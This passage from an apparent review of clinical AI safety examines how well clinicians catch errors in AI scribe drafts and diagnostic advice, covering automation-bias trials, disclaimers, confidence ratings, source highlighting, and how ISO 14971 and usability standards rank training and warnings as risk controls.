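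Taylor and colleagues propose tracking how much physicians edit the drafts over time, so that a hospital notices when physicians become less vigilant. But editing also falls when the drafts improve. A hospital could tell which has happened by having someone else compare a small sample of signed notes with the recordings.

### Why self-audit cannot count missed errors

Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, studied 79 clinicians at a medical group in Hawaii who produced more than 25,600 notes with the scribe Abridge over three months. All of the clinicians attended an instructional session first. The study relied on them to check their own notes for inaccuracies before filing them, and they answered a short survey about 494 of the notes.

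Clinicians gave 86.6% of these notes one of the top two marks for accuracy and 4.7% one of the bottom two. They said 21.1% needed no editing and 83.6% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that self-auditing is prone to bias and unsuited to an in-depth analysis. Their study was mostly about time and burnout.

Even a perfectly honest self-audit has a more basic limit, because nobody can report an error they did not notice. If clinicians notice a share *c* of the errors, then:

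**Reported rate = true rate × c**

Suppose 30% of drafts contain one error each. Clinicians who notice 90% of the errors will report an error rate of 27%, and clinicians who notice 30% will report 9%. The second group's scribe looks three times as safe, although its drafts contain just as many errors and more of them reach the record.

Self-audit cannot measure the errors in signed notes. A conscientious clinician corrects every error he or she notices before signing, so any errors that remain are ones the same clinician missed. A self-audit of the signed notes would report no errors, however many there were.

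The Davis figure, that 11.5% of drafts contained a hallucination, has the same weakness to a lesser degree. If the physicians noticed only a third of the hallucinations, the real rate was about 35%. They probably noticed more than that because they had been at the visits.

The Hawaiian data also suggest that clinicians spend little time reviewing each note. Among frequent users, time spent on notes fell from 7.1 to 5.6 minutes per appointment, while the average note grew by 7% to 6,121 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. At an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, reading the whole note takes just over four minutes, which leaves about a minute and a half to compare it with memory and correct it. Clinicians can skim parts they know, such as old test results, so this doesn't prove that they review carelessly. But *For the record* reports that in simulations clinicians needed an average of 4.5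 minutes to edit each draft.

### Trained physicians and wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians with AI training would resist wrong advice. They ran the trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

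Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, ordinary medical references, or both. The recommendations were unaltered for 22 physicians, but for the other 22 the researchers had inserted errors into those for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

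| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (9.1 to 18.9) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The preprint gave a slightly wider interval for the accuracy score, from 8.3 to 19.7 points, with the same estimate.

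#### Why the adjusted gap is larger

The raw gap is the difference between the two averages. The adjusted gap comes from a statistical model that tries to account for other differences between the groups being compared. In a similar trial in the United States, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) used a model that accounted for some physicians doing better than others on every case, and for some cases being harder than others (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*).

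When participants run out of time, the groups being compared may not have answered the same mix of cases. In Goh and colleagues' study, for example, 50 physicians completed 244 of a possible 300 cases.

The mix of completed cases can hide part of an effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that wrong advice lowers every score by 14 points, from 95 to 81 on an easy case and from 75 to 61 on a hard one. The control group completes equal numbers of both and averages 85. The group given wrong advice completes more easy cases (62% of its total) and averages 73.4. The raw gap is then 11.6 points instead of 14. The gap would also shrink if the group given wrong advice happened to contain stronger physicians. Some imbalance of this kind probably explains the difference in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

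#### The effect on a case with an error

Both gaps understate the effect of incorrect advice, because the treatment group received correct advice on three of the six cases. If the physicians did as well on those three as the control group did, the whole difference came from the three cases with incorrect advice, and the raw gap on those cases was twice as large, about 23 points for the accuracy score and 29 points for the top diagnosis.

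Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. If the errors had no effect on the others, physicians who read wrong advice were about 41 points less likely to name the right diagnosis first (29 divided by 0.7). This is a rough estimate from a small trial, but it suggests that an average over all cases and physicians understates the problem for those who read a wrong answer.

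#### What the trial can say about training

Qazi and colleagues showed that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. Their trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, which would mean the course had no effect, or they might have lost 30, which would mean it roughly halved the loss. The trial's stated aim was to measure the extent and patterns of automation bias, not to evaluate the course, according to *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, MedPath's copy of the trial's registration.

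### Whether the source of the advice matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result resembles the known effect of wrong information from any source. A misleading referral letter or a colleague's confident mistake can also lead a physician to the wrong conclusion. If the trial found only this general effect, "automation bias" is a misleading name for it.

The trial cannot settle this because both groups received advice from ChatGPT that differed only in whether it was correct. A direct test would give physicians the same wrong text under different labels, such as a chatbot, a specialist and a textbook. If they followed the text equally often under each label, the reply would be right.

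An older kind of experiment gives it some support. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The researchers made up a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

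| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A category shown on a screen, without the fluent explanation that a language model adds, was enough to mislead most of the radiologists. This only partly supports the reply, because every radiologist believed the advice came from a machine, and the study did not test whether they would have resisted the same suggestion from a colleague.

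Experience in radiology helped a good deal, but even very experienced readers misread more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 residents in breast imaging, also found that those with a higher level of radiology training had about a tenth the odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), though the study was too small for that figure to be reliable. In both studies the protection came from training or experience in radiology, and neither tested a course about AI.

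Qazi and colleagues compared wrong advice with correct advice from a strong model, so the gap they found includes the lost benefit of correct advice. That comparison can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that had a baseline without AI. There, wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy well below the baseline.

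The reply is therefore a plausible explanation of the effect, but it doesn't make the effect smaller. It also leaves out that a popular model can repeat the same mistake to thousands of clinicians, whereas one colleague's mistake usually affects a few patients.

#### Forming a view first

If the problem is wrong information in general, a course might help clinicians more by teaching them when to look at AI advice than by teaching them how a language model works. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were more likely to defer to it. The researchers had expected this of laypeople but were surprised to see it so clearly in experienced clinicians.

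The *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* had a similar result. Clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases with AI suggestions, compared with 37.2% without them. They rarely replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestion.

Such reversals could hardly have been common, so their rarity is less reassuring than it sounds beside Qazi and colleagues' result. GPT-5 alone had the right diagnosis in its top three in 77.1% of the cases, so a model of that quality would be wrong in about 23%. If clinicians were right without help in 37% of those, the model could have turned a right answer into a wrong one in only about 8.5% of all cases. The share was probably smaller still, because cases the model gets wrong are likely to be hard for people too. Low harm in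 such a trial may only mean that the model was seldom wrong when the clinician was right.

### Studies in which everyone had the training

Before the trial with planted errors, the same researchers had trained 60 physicians and then given only one group access to a language model. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a very large benefit from access. Both groups had taken the training, so it does not explain the difference between them, which is an effect of the model.

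It may not be directly comparable with Goh and colleagues' trial, where the physicians took no course and access to GPT-4 made almost no difference.

| | United States, no course | Pakistan, everyone trained |
|---|---|---|
| Score with ordinary references only | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Score with the model as well | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Adjusted difference | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |

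*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that AI support may help more when it comes with literacy training. Comparing these two trials gives only weak evidence for that. The American physicians scored 74% without the model, so they had much less to gain. The Pakistani physicians had 75 minutes instead of 60, and the trials took place a year or more apart. Any of these differences could matter more than the course. In Goh and colleagues' trial, the benefit was 5 points for physicians who used language models more than once a month and about zero for the rest, but both estimates were too uncertain to show a real difference.

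Trained physicians also failed to use good advice. In the 60-physician trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians with access to it. They must have rejected or overlooked correct suggestions, or not asked for them. This is the opposite of the error in the planted-error trial, so a course that only taught physicians to be more suspicious of AI could reduce that error but lead them to reject more correct suggestions.

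In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, stayed the same for 94, and worsened for 26, or 29% of those whose accuracy changed.

Students whose accuracy improved or worsened reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They apparently noticed the influence but could not tell whether it was good. The weakest students gained the most, although some of that may be chance, because a student who does unusually badly on a first attempt is likely to do better on a second even without help. Every student had heard the lecture, so the exercise cannot show whether there would have been more than 26 bad changes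 without it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested an on-screen prompt with another 72 physicians, all with AI training, so training did not vary in this study either.

#### Surveys and tests of AI literacy

Surveys that compare trained and untrained staff cannot easily separate the effect of training from differences between people who chose to take it and those who didn't. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* reports a survey of nurses at one Romanian hospital about a non-generative AI system that warns when patients are deteriorating. Nurses with governance training were more likely to report using the system according to procedure. The association weakened when the researchers took the nurses' legal literacy into account, and was no longer statistically significant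 after a further weighting.

The training may still have worked. If it did so by raising literacy, comparing nurses with equal literacy would remove that effect from the comparison. The researchers rightly make no causal claim.

There is also no agreed test of clinicians' ability to catch errors. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, argues that hospitals should treat AI health literacy as infrastructure, but presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Her review found no validated instrument for this literacy, which she defines as including the ability to recognise hallucinations. The best-known scale for digital health literacy dates from 2006 and measures how competent people feel, and people consistently overestimate their competence. If staff report more confidence after a course, that is therefore little evidence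 that they will catch a wrong dose.

### A trial of the training itself

To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign clinicians to it at random, as in the trial of a prompting guide proposed earlier. The clinicians without the course should spend the same time on something unrelated, so that extra attention alone could not explain a difference. Both groups would then review the same drafts, which could follow the design in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, where each flawed note is paired with an error-free version.

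The twins matter because a clinician can catch more errors by distrusting everything. The researchers should count how often clinicians delete or alter correct statements, as well as how many errors they leave in. The same applies to diagnostic advice, as these invented scores illustrate.

| Group | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice | Average if the advice is wrong in 10% of cases |
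|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 85 | 60 | 82.5 |
| Training that makes physicians distrust all advice | 78 | 67 | 76.9 |
| Training that helps them tell good advice from bad | 85 | 70 | 83.5 |

If a trial reported only the scores with wrong advice, both courses would look successful, although the first would leave patients worse off overall. The gap between the columns would also be misleading, because it is smallest for the harmful course.

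Such a trial need not be large. Suppose untrained clinicians miss 70% of planted errors and the course lowers that to 50%. Researchers would need about 93 readings of planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, if every reading were independent. But a clinician who catches one error is more likely to catch another, and Goh and colleagues planned for a correlation of up to 0.15 between one participant's results. With that correlation and four errors per clinician, the trial needs 34 clinicians in each group, or 68 in all, which is close to the size of existing trials. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 70% to 60%, would take about 260 clinicians in all.

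Making the test realistic is harder. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the cases, and people who see errors that often may stay more alert than they would in a clinic. If only one draft in ten contained an error, each clinician would have to read 40 drafts to see four errors. At 4.5 minutes a draft, that would take three hours, not counting any repeat test some months later to check whether the effect of the course has lasted.

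## Warnings, disclaimers and confidence ratings on the screen

A message on the screen takes little time to read and appears with every output, whereas a training course takes hours and its effect may fade. There are three kinds of message. A general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", is the same for every output. A statement of average accuracy gives the share of test cases that the tool gets right, say 90%. A cue about a particular output, such as a red light or a highlighted sentence, varies with what the model has written. All three can reduce the share of errors that readers miss, but not the number of errors the model makes.

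### Why only a specific cue shows where to look

Suppose a clinician has 100 drafts to read and ten contain an important error. A general disclaimer appears on all 100, so it doesn't help the clinician find those ten. At best, the clinician reads every draft a little more carefully. A statement that 90% of drafts are correct helps the clinician decide how much checking is worthwhile, but not which drafts to check.

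A specific cue can narrow the search if it appears more often on wrong drafts than on correct ones. Let *e* be the share of drafts with an error, *s* the share of those drafts that the cue flags, and *f* the share of correct drafts that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged draft is wrong is:

**P(error | flag) = s × e / (s × e + f × (1 − e))**

If *s* is 80% and *f* is 20%, the cue flags 26 of the 100 drafts, and eight of them (31%) are wrong. Only two of the other 74 (3%) are wrong, so the clinician can spend most of their time on the 26.

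*Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten invented cases, found almost no linear relationship between the share of DeepSeek R1's answers with a disclaimer and the share that was potentially harmful. Models add disclaimers to only some answers, so a disclaimer could in principle help readers spot the potentially harmful ones, but it did not in this study.

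### How often models add disclaimers

Two studies seem to contradict each other. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 onwards. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022, when the only model tested was GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 0.97% in 2025. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, collected 908 answers from four models in July 2025, and 97% of the answers advised the patient to consult a professional.

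The difference is mostly in how the two studies defined a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give advice, while Reis and colleagues put disclaimers and referrals on a single scale, with an urgent referral at the top.

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) automatically classified 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. They found that 85% of the answers recommended seeing a professional and 11% included a disclaimer. The 85% figure may be too high, since human coders found such a recommendation in only 74% of the answers they checked.

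Disclaimers appeared in 6% of answers when the case was written as if a clinician were asking, and in 14% when it was written as if a caregiver or the patient were asking. The rate also depended heavily on the model. Qwen 3.5 Plus added a disclaimer to 91% of its answers, while 21 of the 41 models did so in fewer than 2%.

Models can also drop disclaimers when a question includes images. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions about low back pain but in 28% of answers to questions with images. ChatGPT 5 Plus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included them in every text answer and in none of the image answers.

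These figures cover only the text of the models' answers. Products such as ChatGPT and Gemini also display a fixed, general disclaimer below the conversation, so users see one even when the answer contains none.

### Whether readers act on a general disclaimer

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak and colleagues tested a fixed warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases that fitted two diagnoses equally well, chose one diagnosis for each case, and then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) report in their review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, that the warning did not change how students responded to the advice.

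The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so a student who switched diagnosis was not necessarily wrong. The trial therefore measured deference to advice and did not test whether a warning helps readers notice false statements.

Studies of disclaimers for people seeking health advice have had mixed results. In *But it sounded confident*, disclaimers had a modest and inconsistent association with users' willingness to seek a second opinion, and did not increase it in one low-risk scenario about a rash. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, tested spoken disclaimers. According to Reis and colleagues, participants who heard one were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. In interviews, however, some participants found the disclaimer obvious or confusing, and one dismissed it as the designers'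 way to "Cover Yourself".

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies, few of them in medicine, and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. More specific information seems to work better. In one study, telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them check for errors in three kinds of task. A scribe could display a similar line asking clinicians to check allergies and confirm who takes each medicine. The line would be the same on every note, but it would direct attention to the kinds of statement most likely to matter.

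Longer explanations can change attitudes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 500 US adults into five groups. One group of 116 saw only the usual fixed one-line warning. The other 384 first read cards that described risks of language models with examples, and some also read how the models work. Everyone then read the same five health conversations.

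Average trust in AI for health information was 2.73 out of 5 among people who had read the cards, compared with 3.13 among those who had not. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general cards did. But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model (3.85 against 3.97, a difference that chance could explain).

Zhou and colleagues did not test whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Every group saw either the fixed line or the cards, so the experiment can't show what the line achieves compared with no warning. People who knew more about AI reported more confidence after reading the cards. Warnings may therefore work better alongside training, but this was one of 15 similar exploratory comparisons and could be a coincidence.

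#### Repeated warnings

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that people stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer, whatever the topic or risk. It also suggests that some readers take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments above were too short to test the first. The medical students saw three cases, and the participants in Zhou and colleagues' study saw five conversations. By comparison, clinicians in the Gold Coast trial used their scribe for an average of 75 consultations each. If people do get used to warnings, short experiments will overstate the effect of disclaimers in routine work.

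### When the product invites reliance

A disclaimer may also conflict with what the rest of the product encourages people to do. Numan, a British digital health company, explored this in the MHRA's AI Airlock with Nu, a chatbot that coaches patients in its weight loss programme. The company presents Nu as a wellbeing tool and says it is not for diagnosis or treatment.

Workshop participants considered four versions of Nu. The first gave general lifestyle advice, the second used data such as sleep and activity, and the third used blood test results that a clinician had reviewed. The fourth also remembered the patient's history and tailored its advice. Participants thought general coaching was fairly easy to keep within a wellbeing role, but coaching that used blood tests was much harder. Telling a patient that a result shows low iron might count as education, but adding advice to take supplements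 makes it more like medical care.

Numan's chapter in the MHRA case study report concludes that disclaimers are unlikely to be enough when a product's functions encourage users to seek or rely on health-related interpretation. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, delegates also thought simple disclaimers offered too little protection against use beyond a product's purpose, and wanted manufacturers to build technical limits into the software.

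This is workshop opinion, not MHRA policy. Nobody measured how patients responded to a disclaimer, and technical problems prevented a live demonstration of the prototype. The participants were also mainly discussing whether a disclaimer could keep Nu from counting as a medical device, not whether patients would heed it. Still, their reasoning applies to both questions, because a patient who asks about a blood test and receives a personal explanation has little reason to think it isn't meant to be used.

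### A trial of ratings beside the advice

Qazi and colleagues had found that wrong advice lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points. They tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. They recruited 72 physicians with at least ten hours of training in using a language model. Each physician assessed six written cases and could open a panel showing ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each case. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

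One randomly chosen group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests at the top of the panel and, next to the recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light for that case. The software calculated the rating by averaging estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 of how likely the recommendation was to be right.

According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the mean fell below ChatGPT's average accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the average accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% (mean 85%) would produce a red light, and ratings of 98%, 95% and 95% (mean 96%) would produce an orange one.

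Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point drop that wrong advice caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The interval includes both a very small benefit and a large one.

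The two cues always appeared together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The accuracy figure may have made physicians more careful in general, or the lights may have directed them to the bad recommendations. Any unusual addition to the panel might also have made them pause. Separating these effects would take groups that saw only one cue and, ideally, a group whose lights were unrelated to the quality of the advice.

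#### What an average can hide

The trial's abstract gives a single score for all six cases and does not separate correct from incorrect advice. Separate scores would matter here because half of the recommendations were wrong, probably a far larger share than in practice. The table shows three hypothetical ways to reach the same 7.6 points.

| Effect of the cues | Change with correct advice | Change with wrong advice | Average in the trial | Average if 10% of advice is wrong |
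|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians reject more wrong advice | 0 | +15.2 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| They also reject some correct advice | −5 | +20.2 | +7.6 | −2.5 |
| They also accept more correct advice | +5 | +10.2 | +7.6 | +5.5 |

In the second row, introducing the lights would make a hospital's physicians slightly worse on average, even though the trial had succeeded. The registration includes a plan to compare the effect across the different signals. Separate results for correct and wrong advice would be even more useful.

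### When the rating itself is wrong

A confidence rating can mark good advice as unreliable or bad advice as reliable. The second error is more dangerous, because a physician may check the advice less carefully than they would with no rating.

The trial may have made this failure look rarer than it would be in practice. GPT-5.1, one of the three raters, was judging recommendations that contained errors inserted by people. When ChatGPT makes the mistake itself, the same model may well rate it highly. The other two models learned from similar text and could also rate it highly, in which case averaging the three ratings would not help.

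Some evidence suggests that high confidence ratings can do harm. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that low confidence scores made users agree with the system less and take longer. High scores slightly increased trust but caused a small but significant drop in performance, which the paper attributes to overreliance.

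How good a rating has to be depends on how readers respond to it. If *s* is again the share of errors that the cue flags, and readers catch a share *a* of the flagged errors and *b* of the others, then:

**Share of errors caught = s × a + (1 − s) × b**

Suppose clinicians catch 30% of errors without a cue, roughly as in the experiment with draft messages. With the cue, they catch 60% of flagged errors but only 10% of the rest, because they have come to rely on it. The cue must then flag 40% of errors to match unaided review. A single run of Masimov and colleagues' automatic checker found 36% to 41% of confirmed hallucinations, so it would make almost no difference. Three runs found 71% to 80%, which would raise the share of errors that clinicians catch to between 46% and 50%. These catch rates are assumptions, but the example shows why developers should measure how many unflagged errors clinicians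 catch, as well as how many flagged ones.

Doubt expressed in words has a similar effect to a low confidence score. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but…", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. This improves a clinical tool only if such phrases appear mainly on wrong answers.

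### Source links and highlighted passages

Even without a confidence rating, a link from each statement to its source makes checking quicker. If a patient mentions a rash after penicillin but the AI scribe's note says "no known drug allergies", a link to the part of the transcript about allergies would let the clinician find the mistake. A guideline tool could link a recommended dose to the passage it came from.

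Blanchard and colleagues report that source citations are associated with less reliance on incorrect answers, and that explanations without sources increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to verify, while an explanation can make it seem complete without helping the reader check it.

A link helps only if someone opens it and the source supports the statement. GPT-4o's ibuprofen answer, for example, cited a real study that did not support it. If each link takes six seconds to open and read, a clinician with 90 seconds to spare can check only 15 statements, or half of a 30-sentence note.

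Highlighting could direct that time to the statements most likely to be wrong. The software would compare the draft with its source, as Tortus's checker does, but mark the doubtful passages and leave the clinician to decide. This avoids the errors that automatic rewriting can introduce. However, only 47% of the claims that Masimov and colleagues' checker rejected were hallucinations. If a highlighting tool were no more accurate, about half of its marks would be false alarms, and clinicians might start to ignore them.

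Blanchard and colleagues report that highlighting has changed people's behaviour in experiments, but the studies they review used tasks such as choosing a car and answering law school admission questions. None tested highlighting on clinicians reviewing notes. Highlighting the draft also cannot reveal an omission, because there is no text to highlight. To show omissions, the software would have to mark the relevant statements in the transcript that are missing from the note.

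## How risk management standards rank labelling and training

Training, warnings and highlighted passages leave the final check to a clinician, and a medical device maker has to decide how much protection that check provides. ISO 14971, the main international standard for such decisions, ranks instructions and training below changes to the product.

The standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2019) sets out a process for managing risk. It requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the acceptable level. Companies can also apply the process to products that some countries do not class as medical devices, so the maker of an AI scribe can use it whatever the scribe's legal status.

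### From a false sentence to a harmed patient

Van Vroonhoven (2022), who works for the device maker Philips, explains the process in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*. For the invented patient whose penicillin rash became "no known drug allergies", it would run roughly as follows.

1. The maker describes what the scribe is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. It drafts notes for a doctor to review, and a hurried doctor may sign one unread.
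2. The maker names the hazard, which is a potential source of harm. Here it is the false allergy line.
3. The maker traces the events that could lead to harm. The GP misses the line and signs the note. Months later another doctor relies on it and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and the patient takes it and has a reaction.
4. The maker estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is.
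5. If the risk fails the maker's criteria, the maker adds controls and estimates the residual risk, meaning what remains.
6. The maker weighs all the residual risks together against the product's benefits, and keeps collecting safety information after release.

Taking the amoxicillin is what the standard calls a hazardous situation, because it exposes the patient to the hazard. A maker can split the probability of harm, *P*, into the probability that this situation occurs (*P1*) and the probability that it then causes harm (*P2*):

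**P = P1 × P2**

Suppose one draft in 1,000 falsely denies a penicillin allergy, GPs miss half of these errors, and one in ten of the affected patients later receives penicillin because of the note. *P1* is then 5 in 100,000 notes. If one in 20 of those patients has a serious reaction, *P* is 2.5 per million notes, or 25 serious reactions for a product that writes ten million notes a year. In this invented example, training can lower the share of errors that GPs miss, which is one factor in *P1*, but it cannot change the chance of a reaction once a patient has taken the drug.

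The maker has to repeat the estimate for milder reactions, since a mild harm that happens often can be a greater risk than a rare severe one. If the residual risk is still too high and no further control is practicable, the maker can examine whether the benefits outweigh it. If they don't, the remaining choices are to change or abandon the product, or to restrict its intended use.

### Why instructions come last

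ISO 14971 lists three kinds of control in order of preference. The scribe examples in the table do not come from the standard.

| Order | Control | Example from other devices | Possible equivalent in a scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inherently safe design | Live electrical parts that nobody can touch | Software copies allergies from the health record, and the model cannot write that line |
| 2 | Protective measures | Covers, barriers and alarms | A checker compares the draft with the transcript |
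| 3 | Information for safety | A warning against reusing a single-use device | Instructions and training to check allergies before signing |

Guidance from the FDA, the US device regulator, on human factors (the study of how people use devices) explains why labelling and training rank low. Both rely on users to remember the information or look it up. The label may not be at hand when they need it, and people forget what they learn in training. If 80% of clinicians read an instruction, 80% of those remember it and 80% of those act on it, only 51% follow it, whereas a checker built into the product runs on every note.

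The ranking sets what manufacturers should try first. It does not guarantee that every protective measure works better than every training course, and it does not make instructions optional. Unless a design change completely removes the possibility of a mistake, the FDA wants manufacturers to address the hazard in the labelling and in any training.

The standard's categories fit language models imperfectly. A mitigation prompt is an instruction to the model rather than the user, so it belongs with the controls inside the product. A prompting guide for staff is information for safety. On-screen messages are harder to classify. The FDA counts alerts about hazardous conditions, and some warning screens, as protective measures, so a red light beside a doubtful draft could rank above a paragraph in the manual, even though both depend on how the clinician responds.

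### When a warning counts as a control

For some years, European device makers had reason to think they could not count information for users as reducing risk. An annex to BSI's *BS EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012), the British edition of the European version, told them not to attribute "any additional risk reduction" to it. The reasoning was that European law required makers to inform users about residual risks, which implied that the information did not reduce those risks further.

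The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, argues that the annex confused information about a risk with instructions for avoiding it. A statement that an electrical device carries a risk of shock helps a buyer decide whether to use it but doesn't prevent shocks, whereas an instruction to unplug the device before opening it can. Team-NB, an association of the European bodies that certify devices, took the same view in 2014. According to van Vroonhoven, the current edition of ISO 14971 also separates disclosure of residual risk, which describes the remaining risk, from information for safety, which tells the user what to do or avoid.

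Under this distinction, "AI can make mistakes" is a disclosure, and a scribe's maker cannot count it as reducing risk. "Before signing, compare the allergy line with the transcript" could count towards risk reduction if the maker can show that it works. ISO 14971 requires evidence that each control is in place and effective, and the maker must also check that it creates no new risk. For a course, the maker can use attendance records to show that the training took place, but would need to test what clinicians then do to show that it is effective.

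Any kind of control can create new risks. An AI scribe that copies allergies from the health record would miss one that the patient mentions for the first time today, and a course that teaches clinicians to be suspicious of its notes could lead them to delete true statements.

### Testing instructions on the people who will use them

Makers usually test instructions through usability engineering, for which the international standard is IEC 62366-1. The standard covers screens and buttons, but also whether essential training is effective and warnings are suitable. According to MHRA's *Human factors and usability engineering* (2021), users should not have to read, understand and remember complex instructions, and a statement of compliance with the standard is not enough without evidence.

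IEC 62366-1 distinguishes use error from abnormal use. A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result the maker did not intend or the user did not expect. A GP who reads the draft and misses the false allergy line makes a use error if the maker relied on review to catch it. Abnormal use is a deliberate departure from normal use that no further reasonable change to the interface could control. The definition's examples include intentional disregard of information for safety.

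ISO 14971 requires makers to consider misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", by professionals as well as lay people. Skipping a long note at the end of a busy clinic is surely predictable, so it would be hard for a maker to justify putting a doctor who signs notes unread in the second category and treating the harm as the doctor's fault. The same applies to a clinician who types a request for a diagnosis into a scribe. Even where use is abnormal, the maker has to consider controls outside the user interface.

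A final usability test that followed the FDA's advice would be a demanding test of a scribe's instructions. Participants should represent the real users, and the company's employees should not normally take part. Participants should use the final design with the final training and labelling, in realistic conditions, including distractions where relevant. They may consult the instructions, but nobody should tell them to. The test should also detect errors that participants do not know they have made, which a satisfaction survey cannot do.

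The FDA recommends that usability tests include at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. A group of that size can reveal many design faults. If one user in ten makes a particular mistake, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 will make it. But 15 participants are too few to measure how well people catch hallucinations. If ten of 15 clinicians caught a planted error, the true catch rate could be from about 38% to 88%. Showing that a course improves the rate would take many more readings. A training course for an AI scribe could therefore pass a usability test of the usual size without good evidence that it improves review.

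### What the AI guidance adds

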